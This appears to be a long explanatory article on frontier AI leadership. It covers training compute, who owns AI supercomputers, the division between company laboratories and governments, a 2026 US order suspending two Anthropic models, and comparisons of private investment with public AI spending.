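# Companies and governments in the AI race: who leads frontier AI development

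## What it means to lead, and how companies came to build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write text and code, interpret images and operate a computer, whereas older AI systems did one job, such as recognising faces. Private companies build nearly all frontier models. The strongest come from a few American companies, chiefly Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). A larger and more scattered group of Chinese companies follows some months behind. Governments buy the models, regulate them, occasionally block them, and compete with one another over AI because they expect it to bring military and economic power.

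Who leads frontier AI development depends on how leadership is defined. The company with the best model may own almost none of the chips that run it. A government that has never trained a frontier model can still force a company to switch one off, as the US Commerce Department in effect did in June 2026.

### How developers make a frontier model

Because capability is hard to measure, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten for training compute when it was released. Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations called FLOPs. The largest training run that Epoch AI had on record by mid-2026, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold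 a year since 2020. Larger runs may well have gone unrecorded, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing the size of their models and the length of their training, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*.

To build a model, developers first collect an enormous number of examples, mostly from the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a standard form. In the next stage, pre-training, software runs billions or trillions of these examples through a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. When the network gets something wrong, an algorithm adjusts these strengths, which are called the model's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months of computation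 on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The resulting base model still needs post-training. Developers train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that people rate well or that a computer can check, such as a correct answer in mathematics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this stage as needing only moderate compute, which now seems out of date. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, with pre-training falling from 67% to 7%.

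The same international report estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the first developer to build one probably spends more. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. A competitor that learns from the leader which ideas work could in principle avoid much of this spending, but there is little evidence that followers do. Final runs took about 23% of research compute at the Chinese developer MiniMax, which fits the theory, but about 12% at Z.ai, also Chinese, which is close to OpenAI's 10%.

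A frontier developer, meaning an organisation that trains such models, needs chips, electricity, data, researchers and a great deal of money. OpenAI's computing capacity was about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The 2025 capacity is enough power to supply roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Epoch AI estimates that a single data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, cost about $35 billion and has the computing power of some 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

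A surplus of one input does not easily make up for a shortage of another. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, yet Qian argues that a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds Chinese developers back, because cheap power helps them run less efficient chips but cannot replace the missing ones. The shortage also makes Chinese companies less attractive to researchers, who have less freedom there to try out ideas. The two countries differ less in data than people often suppose. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so developers in both countries pre-train on largely the same, mostly Western, internet.

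Most customers never get a copy of the model. The developer keeps the weights in a data centre and sells access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests and receive answers. The alternative is an open-weight release, which lets anyone download the model and run it. A developer can stop selling API access to a customer, but it cannot take back weights it has published.

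### Which companies build them

Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the frontier in the United States is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and SpaceXAI also train models on a very large scale, and Amazon and Nvidia have their own models.

China's list is longer and more varied. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all have their own model families alongside their main businesses. In June 2026, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul considers this spread a strength because China stays in contention even if one or two companies fall behind.

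How far Chinese companies trail American ones depends on the measure. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index that Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests a few weeks earlier, which lowered Chinese models' scores a little. Epoch AI, using its own index, found early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Yet Lynch (2026) wrote in April, in *Inside the AI Index*, that the American lead had nearly vanished, because Anthropic's top model was only 2.7% ahead on the ranking that Stanford used. A small percentage gap in scores can coexist with a gap of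 several months, so the April figure is weak evidence that Chinese companies had caught up.

### Four senses of leading

People use "leading" for four advantages: owning the inputs, being able to build the best model, deciding the terms of use, and being able to compel others. Even a perfect ranking of models would therefore only partly show who leads.

Owning the inputs means owning the chips, data centres and power supply. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI. They rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google is unusual in having both a frontier laboratory and an enormous stock of chips. Companies that rent can have their access restricted. Moonshot trains its models largely on rented computers outside China, and on 19 November 2026 a US rule took effect that requires licences for much of that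 business. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas machines.

Rankings are meant to measure which organisation can build the best model. That ability depends on people and methods as well as hardware, and an organisation keeps its lead only until a competitor releases a better model.

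Deciding the terms of use means deciding who gets access, for what purposes, and under what conditions. A developer that offers its model through an API makes these choices, at least at first. Large customers, armies most of all, push back, and the developer may have to give in.

To compel others is to make them act against their own judgement, either by law or by withholding something they cannot replace. States have most, but not all, of this power. In *The AI Balance of Power*, a Council on Foreign Relations essay, Segal warns that large technology firms could cut weaker states off from models or computing power during a dispute over tax or regulation.

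One episode shows that different parties can hold the four advantages. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to stop providing its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national anywhere. In his letter, Lutnick cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company concluded that it had to switch the models off for everyone. Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It understood that the order was prompted by a narrow method of bypassing the model's safeguards, which had exposed a few minor software flaws that other public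 models could also find. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. The department relaxed the controls at the end of June, and Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

Cloud companies owned most of the machines involved. Anthropic had built the models, and until that Friday evening it set the terms for using them, including a rule that it would keep Fable customers' data for 30 days. Only the Commerce Department, which had built none of this technology, could compel the companies to act.

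### From state programmes to company laboratories

That division of roles is fairly new for a technology this strategically important. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. NASA, a government agency, directed the Moon landings, and the Defense Department's research agency paid for ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. Companies did much of the work even then. DuPont built the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb, and North American Aviation built the Apollo command module. But the government ordered and paid for what they built, and decided what to do with it. Segal contrasts this with AI, where private firms are now the largest sources of innovation and know their own models better than regulators do.

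For decades, AI research was mostly academic, and public grants funded much of it. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network they had trained on two gaming graphics cards. Google hired them the next year and bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, in 2017. As training runs grew by several orders of magnitude, they became too expensive for most universities but not for companies with data centres and revenue.

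By 2025 the shift to industry was nearly complete. Industry alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for that year, or 91.6%. Universities and companies made five together, a university made one on its own, and the other two came from elsewhere. Developers offered 45 of the 95 through an API, the most common form of release.

"Notable" needs some care. The list comes from Epoch AI, whose staff pick the models by hand, and a model qualifies if it meets any one of these tests:

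- more than 5,000 citations (a shorter description by Epoch AI puts the bar at 1,000)
- a training run that cost over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the most expensive run to date if that is more
- more than a million monthly users
- the best result of its time, normally on a recognised benchmark
- comparable historical importance
- the judgement of Epoch's staff that it matters as much as models that pass the other tests

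The cost and user tests favour organisations with money and a product. A paper from last year has hardly had time to collect 5,000 citations, so a recent university model qualifies mostly by beating a benchmark. The 91.6% therefore reflects who can train and distribute large models more than who has interesting ideas. That ability matters more at the frontier, where the industry share is, if anything, higher because companies account for the largest training runs.

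The "industry" label does not mean a company is independent of the state. Chinese institutions contributed to 30 of the 95 models, and Segal sees little question that the Communist Party is in command, although the interests of China's technology firms and its government do not always overlap.

### What "arms race" leaves out

In the strict sense, an arms race is between states, though politicians and journalists often use the term for competition in AI. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses Michael D. Wallace's 1979 definition, "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays" of two or more nations. Wallace's other condition, which matters more here, is that the growth must come from the rivalry itself and not from domestic forces outside it. When Google or OpenAI pays for a data centre, the money is not a military outlay, and much of the pressure to spend it comes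 from customers, investors and nearby competitors.

*AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, also argues that building AI tools is largely a business competition, partly because AI is a software tool and not easily made lethal. That second claim has held up less well. Segal recounts that Anthropic's Claude was supporting US military operations in Iran in early 2026. Armed forces do compete over AI, and their spending may eventually meet Wallace's test. But the phrase combines two contests. *AI and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, distinguishes a race among roughly five companies from one between two superpowers.

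AI companies compete within countries as well as between them, and OpenAI's closest rivals are American. They also sell to foreign customers, which an arms manufacturer would usually need permission to do. And a government may hold back its own country's strongest developer, as the US government did in June, which makes little sense if the United States is treated as a single competitor.

The phrase "AI race" is least useful to countries other than the United States and China. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy institute at Cambridge, argues that it reduces their interest in AI to choosing a side, when the closest thing to a zero-sum fight is between companies over market share. These countries depend on decisions made by foreign firms and the governments that can give those firms orders. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, customers in allied countries lost access along with everyone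 else.

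## Who owns the computing power

Anthropic's reliance on rented machines matters because compute limits both what a developer can build and how many customers it can serve.

### Why compute is the limit

A training run needs a certain number of operations, and a larger machine performs more of them per second, so the size of the machine largely determines how long the run takes. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 Epoch AI study by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, assumes that chips average about 40% of their theoretical speed during training. On that assumption, 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips working in 16-bit arithmetic would take about ten weeks to complete a run the size of Grok 4's. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take four years, and the model would be long out of date when it was finished. Developers have been training for longer, and the largest runs lengthened by a factor of 1.4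 each year between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, the largest runs of 2030 would last 16 months, which is probably too long to be worthwhile.

Running a finished model, called inference, also takes compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and inference for roughly a billion users, whereas research took the larger share in 2024. A developer whose product becomes popular has to find more chips or take some from its researchers. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and thought demand from Anthropic and OpenAI was the most likely cause.

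### How companies overtook governments

In 2019 the most powerful AI machine in the world belonged to the US government. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had about 28,000 AI chips, drew 13 megawatts (MW) and cost about $200 million in 2025 prices. By March 2025 the most powerful was Colossus, which xAI had built in Memphis with 200,000 chips. It drew about 300 MW, and its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion.

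Pilz and colleagues measured how widespread this change was. They defined an AI supercomputer as a group of AI chips on one campus that, when it came into service, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading machine. They ran automated web searches covering 2019 to early 2025, used a language model to extract names and chip counts, and checked the candidates by hand. Company announcements and the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers, supplied more entries. In total, they found 501 systems from those years and 225 older ones. After removing planned machines, probable duplicates and doubtful entries, they used the remaining 470 to calculate who owned what.

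A machine counted as private if a company owned it, and as public if a government body or a university did. It counted as mixed if it had owners from both sectors, or if a government had paid more than 25% of the cost of a private project. Renting did not count, so a university that rented chips from Amazon added nothing to the public share.

Companies owned less than 40% of the total performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. A slightly later calculation by Epoch AI, for May 2025, found that 80% was private, 11% mixed and 9% public. Even if every mixed machine counted as public, the public share would be 20%.

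The performance of leading public machines grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, or about 47 over six years, while that of leading company machines grew by 2.7 a year, or nearly 390 over the same period. El Capitan, the largest known public machine, run by the US government at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of Colossus. El Capitan and Frontier, at Oak Ridge, each cost about $600 million, and no government AI machine had cost more. Pilz and colleagues attribute the gap to a change in what the machines were used for. Governments had bought a few for scientific research, while companies found uses that customers would pay for and often built dozens.

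The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, and coverage varies by company. It includes about 43% of the chips Meta was thought to own, less than 4% of the chips Google designs for itself, and none of Apple's chips. A single large machine can change the shares substantially. Colossus alone made up nearly a quarter of all US performance in the dataset. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the private-sector share runs from 69% to 87%.

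The finding probably understates companies' lead, because public bodies usually announce their machines and companies often don't disclose theirs. Public machines may be undercounted in China, where institutions stopped submitting machines to the Top500 in 2022 after earlier announcements had led to US sanctions. Classified government machines would also be missing. But only a very large amount of hidden public computing could reverse a ratio of four to one.

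Ownership is also a poor measure of access, because governments and universities can rent privately owned machines through the cloud. But renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can be too expensive for academic researchers.

### Owning compute and using it

Most of the companies in that 80% are not the ones whose models top the rankings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates ownership by a different method, starting from the number of chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have made or sold and working out who received them. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

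Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone held about 25%, or 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in chips of its own design. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and machines they rent abroad. Pilz and colleagues found 15% in China in March 2025, but they counted known machines by location, and Chinese companies' share of all chips sold has been falling.

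Epoch AI counts chips as owned by whichever company controls them, even where outside investors hold part of the data centre through a joint venture, as they will with Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. "Chinese" means that the buyer is based in China, whether or not it is a state body.

The five developers with the most compute used the following amounts at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates:

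| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

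Together, frontier developers used about 6 million of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running in data centres at the time. Much of the rest runs video recommendation, advertising and open-weight models, or is used by smaller developers and other cloud customers.

Google is the clearest case of an owner with competing interests. It says that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to Anthropic, one of Google DeepMind's closest competitors. It needs some of the rest for search and advertising. Although Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, it is unclear whether Google DeepMind had more available than OpenAI did.

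SpaceXAI had been the only large independent developer to own most of its machines. In spring 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of the newer Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. It evidently did not have enough work of its own to use all of its machines. Anthropic gained the use of about 300,000 H100-equivalents without building anything.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from several suppliers, which reduces their risk of losing access to it. OpenAI added Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026 to its existing suppliers, and Anthropic added CoreWeave in April. Both were also reportedly interested in owning some compute, and Epoch AI noted that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. Having several suppliers makes a developer less vulnerable to any one of them, but does not protect it from a government that can give orders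 to all of them.

Epoch AI's worldwide ownership shares stop at the end of 2025, but it has later figures for individual sites. In November 2026 the three largest sites by power were New Carlisle in Indiana (1,037 MW), Colossus 2 (946 MW) and Stargate Abilene in Texas (824 MW), according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Amazon owns New Carlisle for Anthropic's use, and Oracle owns Stargate Abilene for OpenAI's. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2 and shares it with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

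The order changes when the data centres are ranked by computing power. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and in November it still described Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre. New Carlisle runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Colossus 2 runs on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which deliver about 1,200. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the first two places could easily be reversed.

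### Two public machines in the same units

The US Energy Department's planned Solstice machine will have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and its Equinox machine will have 10,000, both at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. These counts can be compared directly because both machines use Blackwell chips. Comparing counts across chip generations can be misleading because different generations do very different amounts of work.

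The conversion to H100 equivalents divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. This gives 2.53 for the GB200, a common Blackwell chip, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| | Calculation | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Equinox (planned) | 10,000 × 2.53 | 25,300 |
| Solstice (planned) | 100,000 × 2.53 | 253,000 |
| Both public machines | | 278,300 |
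| Colossus 2 (July 2026) | | 1.1 million |
| OpenAI, all sites (end of 2025) | | 1.74 million |

The combined computing power of the two public machines equals about 25% of Colossus 2's and 16% of what OpenAI was using a year ago. Their total would be about a tenth lower if the Energy Department chooses the slightly slower B200 version of Blackwell.

OpenAI published its electrical capacity, 1.9 gigawatts (GW), but not its number of chips, so its computing power has to be estimated. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network equipment, so a megawatt supports about 690 of them. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s is equivalent to about 1,210 H100s. OpenAI rents both. Epoch AI inferred the mix from Nvidia's sales and estimated that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s. A separate estimate from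 OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million. The agreement is reassuring, though either estimate could be off by a quarter or more.

The comparison favors the government because it sets machines that have not yet been built against a fleet that existed a year ago. Some forecasts put OpenAI at 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, with about four times the compute of that fleet. Solstice and Equinox would then equal about 4% of OpenAI's compute.

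In another respect, the comparison is unfair to the public sector, because OpenAI's chips are spread over many sites and about half of them were answering users, whereas Solstice is a single system. Under the same assumptions as before, all of Solstice could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about eight weeks. The public sector could therefore train a model on the scale of 2025's largest known run if no one else used the machine for two months and the preliminary experiments had been done elsewhere.

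*Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle to Build Largest DOE AI Supercomputer* (2025) lists the U.S. Department of Energy, Argonne National Laboratory, Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle as partners. Nvidia supplies the chips. The department described the financing as "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry" but gave no figures for either side's contribution.

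A related deal at Oak Ridge gives some idea of Argonne's terms, though they may differ. Tom's Hardware reported that the Oak Ridge laboratory hosts the machines, the chipmaker AMD and its partners pay for the hardware and software, and both sides use the machines. In GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026), an Oak Ridge director said the laboratory is leasing its first machine, Lux, rather than buying it. The laboratory operates Lux and provides the data, space, power and cooling.

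Scientists at Argonne and across the country can use the laboratory's machines to train models for open science under the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission programme. Industry also gets a share of the time, so the government will have fewer than 278,300 H100-equivalents for its own use, though the size of industry's share is unpublished. Under the rules Pilz and colleagues used, Solstice would probably count as mixed public-private.

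Neither machine was finished by the middle of 2026. Nvidia had expected Equinox in the first half of the year, but ALCF's *Genesis Mission*, a page from Argonne's computing centre, still described both as in the early stages of development. In the meantime, Oracle was to give the department's researchers access to chips that Oracle owned, which makes the department another customer of a cloud company.

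### What governments can still hold back

Companies that own their machines still need chips, electricity and sites for their data centers, and different governments have a say in each.

The US government has far more control over chips than any other government. American companies design most of the leading chips, and the United States controls several of the inputs that chip factories depend on. It has used export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods abroad, to keep its best chips and chip-making equipment from China. One result is that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own chips, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

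Countries friendly to the United States are also vulnerable to its export controls. France, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have all invested in domestic computing, often called sovereign AI. Pilz and colleagues point out that Washington could withhold chips from such projects if they threatened American dominance. Export controls give Washington much less leverage over American companies building in the United States.

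Pilz and colleagues calculated that if the trend from 2019 to 2025 continued, the leading machine of 2030 would need 2 million chips and 9 GW of power, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. They thought the chips could be obtained, but that so much power would be very hard to secure in one place because of permits, scarce equipment and local opposition.

So far companies have built faster than the trend predicted. The trend implied that the leading machine would have 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, but Meta's Prometheus site had already reached about 760,000 in May. It also implied that the first 1 GW machine would arrive in the middle of 2027, but New Carlisle had passed 1 GW by November 2026. Whether companies stay ahead will depend on the next round of sites. The largest of these, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should need about 2.3 GW in 2028.

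A company can also get around a shortage of electricity by splitting a training run across several sites, as Google DeepMind reportedly did with Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. This gives any single town or state less leverage when it refuses a permit.

US federal policy has so far been to remove obstacles to building data centres. The Energy Department described the Argonne deal as following a presidential order to speed up data centre permits. But a public owner of land and power can ask for something in return, as Oak Ridge did when it received computing time in exchange for space and electricity.

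The largest deal of this kind is in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati company G42 is building a ten-square-mile campus to operate with American companies. Its planned capacity is 5 GW. Epoch AI expected the first part, for OpenAI, to open in December 2026 with about 250,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Solstice. Abu Dhabi could delay the rest by refusing land or electricity, and Washington could delay it by refusing licences for the chips.

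## Private investment and public research money

Companies own most of the world's AI computing power because they have spent the most on it. It is harder to work out how much more they spend than governments, since the usual comparisons mix four kinds of money. Capital expenditure buys things a company will use for years, such as data centres and chips. Investment in an AI company buys a share of it, usually in the hope of a profit. A research budget pays for new knowledge, whether or not anyone can sell it. Government purchasing pays for software and services that agencies use.

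Adding private investment to capital expenditure would overstate how much private money there is, because the same dollar can count in both totals. When a fund buys shares in OpenAI, the money counts as private investment. OpenAI then spends much of it on computing, which cost the company $16.3 billion in 2025 by Stanford HAI's count. The cloud company that collects the rent may use it to buy more chips, which counts as capital expenditure.

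### The latest totals

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft expect $720–740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates this total from the guidance the companies gave investors in October: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The total based on January's guidance was about $640 billion. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. Microsoft, however, cut its figure by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

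Private investment in 2025 came to $285.9 billion in US AI companies and $12.4 billion in Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI. A few deals account for much of the US total, including a single round in which OpenAI raised $40 billion. The data come from Quid, which tracks deals, and cover private financing such as venture capital for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Acquisitions, minority stakes and stock market listings are counted in a separate, larger total. The figures also leave out the state guidance funds that the Chinese government uses to steer money into chosen industries.

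The US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research and development in fiscal 2025, according to *Innovation Lightbulb* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel set up by Congress, urged the government to double this spending every year, to $16 billion in fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in fiscal 2026. Actual spending was about a fifth of the 2025 target and a tenth of the 2026 one.

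*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) covers 1,743 federal contracts that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, which would be worth $91.8 billion if used in full. The Defense Department accounted for $90.7 billion (98.9%) of that potential value.

### What the ratios can show

Stanford HAI also keeps a broader count of US public money for AI. It covers contracts, grants and Other Transaction Agreements, which are flexible deals outside the normal purchasing rules, and comes to $20.4 billion for the twelve years from 2013 to 2024. Several comparisons are possible:

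| Comparison | Calculation ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| US private investment in 2025 to US public AI spending in 2013–24 | 285.9 ÷ 20.4 | 14 |
| US private investment to US public AI spending, both in 2013–24 | 471.4 ÷ 20.4 | 23 |
| US private investment to US public AI spending, both in 2024 | 109 ÷ 5.9 | 19 |
| Four companies' capital expenditure in 2026 to federal non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 | 730 ÷ 3.3 | 221 |

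The first ratio, which people usually quote, compares one year of private money with twelve years of public money. It is the smallest of the four ratios. Over equal periods, private investors outspent the federal government by about 20 to 1.

Even the matched ratios compare different kinds of funding. Private investors buy shares, including in companies that use AI for finance, medicine or advertising. Only about 42% of the worldwide total in 2025 went into the category that covers AI infrastructure, models, research and governance. Of the $20.4 billion in public money, $15.9 billion was grants, which give the government no shares. The ratios are good evidence of who can finance a large company, but weaker evidence of who funds more research.

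The ratio of 221 is the most striking, but it is the least informative about research because it compares four companies' worldwide spending on buildings and machines with one government's budget for a particular kind of research. It does show the difference in scale, since the four companies spend the equivalent of that federal research budget in under two days.

OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025, which implies it spent roughly $8 billion on research compute. That is about two and a half times what the federal government spent on all non-defence AI research in the fiscal year. The comparison is rough because the federal figure includes salaries and OpenAI's does not, but adding OpenAI's salaries would widen the gap.

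### Why the public totals disagree

The $7.2 billion in obligations and the $91.8 billion in ceilings describe the same contracts. An obligation is money that the government has legally committed to pay, while a ceiling is the most that an agency may order under a contract. Private investment in 2025 was 40 times the obligations, even though the obligations built up over two and a half years. It was only 3 times the ceilings, but that ratio makes the government look like a more serious rival because agencies often order much less than the ceiling allows.

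The counting method matters almost as much. Denford and colleagues included a contract if its description contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI". This counts the whole value of a contract in which AI is a minor part, and misses an AI system described only as targeting software. Stanford HAI counts only the money that agencies committed after AI first appeared in an award, and adjusts for commitments that they soon cancelled. Its total for contracts and Other Transaction Agreements in 2024 is $810 million, of which the Defense Department accounted for 74%. Some of the difference between the two counts is real growth in 2025 and early 2026, but how much is hard to tell because nobody has applied both methods to the same months.

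Both counts rely on public records, so they miss classified contracts, and the $3.3 billion research figure excludes defence altogether. The true military total is certainly higher, but matching private investors in 2024 would have taken about $100 billion of hidden AI spending, roughly the entire US intelligence budget.

Private investment figures are distorted in the other direction, because published capital expenditure covers everything a company builds. *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (Khaleej Times, 2026) explains that companies do not consistently disclose the AI share. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital expenditure. The rest went to other parts of the business, which also runs warehouses and delivery networks. Executives say AI demand drives most of the spending on data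 centres. However, the four-company total omits some big spenders, including Oracle, which spent $55.7 billion in its last fiscal year.

European figures need even more caution. Stanford HAI found about $3.7 billion of public AI contracts across European countries in 2013–24, including $1.6 billion in the United Kingdom, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. Many of these are framework agreements, which set terms for later orders and report only a maximum value. Comparable data on European grants do not exist, so the $3.7 billion is not comparable with the American total of $20.4 billion, which includes grants. The closest American equivalent is the $4.6 billion in contracts and Other Transaction Agreements. European governments' AI purchases are therefore closer to those of the US government than the headline totals suggest. They are also rising fast, with 28% of the British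 total and 40% of the German total dating from 2024. Even so, Amazon's planned capital expenditure for about six days of 2026 equals the value of all twelve years of European contracts.

### What each kind of money pays for

Investors who buy shares in a developer need it to earn money eventually, and this affects which research gets done. Meta told investors in October that its AI model, Muse, was very expensive to run, but that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would allow it to turn a profit once revenue grew. Researchers at Meta therefore have a commercial reason to work on cheaper inference. Alphabet has a similar problem with search, because its AI answers and the Gemini chatbot do not yet bring in as much advertising revenue as traditional links do.

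CSIS argues that public and private research money complement each other. Companies concentrate on late-stage research and on turning knowledge into products, while governments pay for early ideas that companies later build on. Federal money supported some of the first AI programs in the 1950s, a chatbot in the 1960s and systems for medical diagnosis in the 1970s. The economic argument for public funding is that companies spend less on research than would be best for society, because some of the benefits spill over to people who did not pay for it. CSIS names interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), cybersecurity and privacy as areas where this happens.

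The division between private and public research is not strict. The transformer came from Google, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both employ interpretability researchers. Cybersecurity is also an odd choice for public funding, since companies sell a great deal of it. The spillover argument still holds, because it claims only that companies underinvest in research that largely benefits others. A developer has most reason to study a model's inner workings when the results help it sell or defend its own model, and less reason to study smaller models or methods that mainly help others.

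The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health, provided 42% of US AI-related grant money in 2024. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic science, provided 38%, and the Department of Energy provided 6%. The health department's share has risen steeply since 2020, so a growing part of public research money pays for applying AI to medicine.

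These grants averaged about $710,000 over 2013–24, while the average private investment deal worldwide in 2025 was $66.5 million, about 94 times as much. A grant of that size can support a few researchers for a few years, but not a frontier training run.

Government purchasing steers the field less than contract ceilings would lead one to expect, because little of the money goes directly to frontier developers. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026) lists Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the dominant contractors by value. These organisations mostly build systems for agencies and advise on them, though they may pass some of the money on to OpenAI or Anthropic when they use those companies' models. Their contracts mainly pay for fitting existing AI into government work, and give the government few chances to decide what the next model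 will be good at.

### The weak point of private funding

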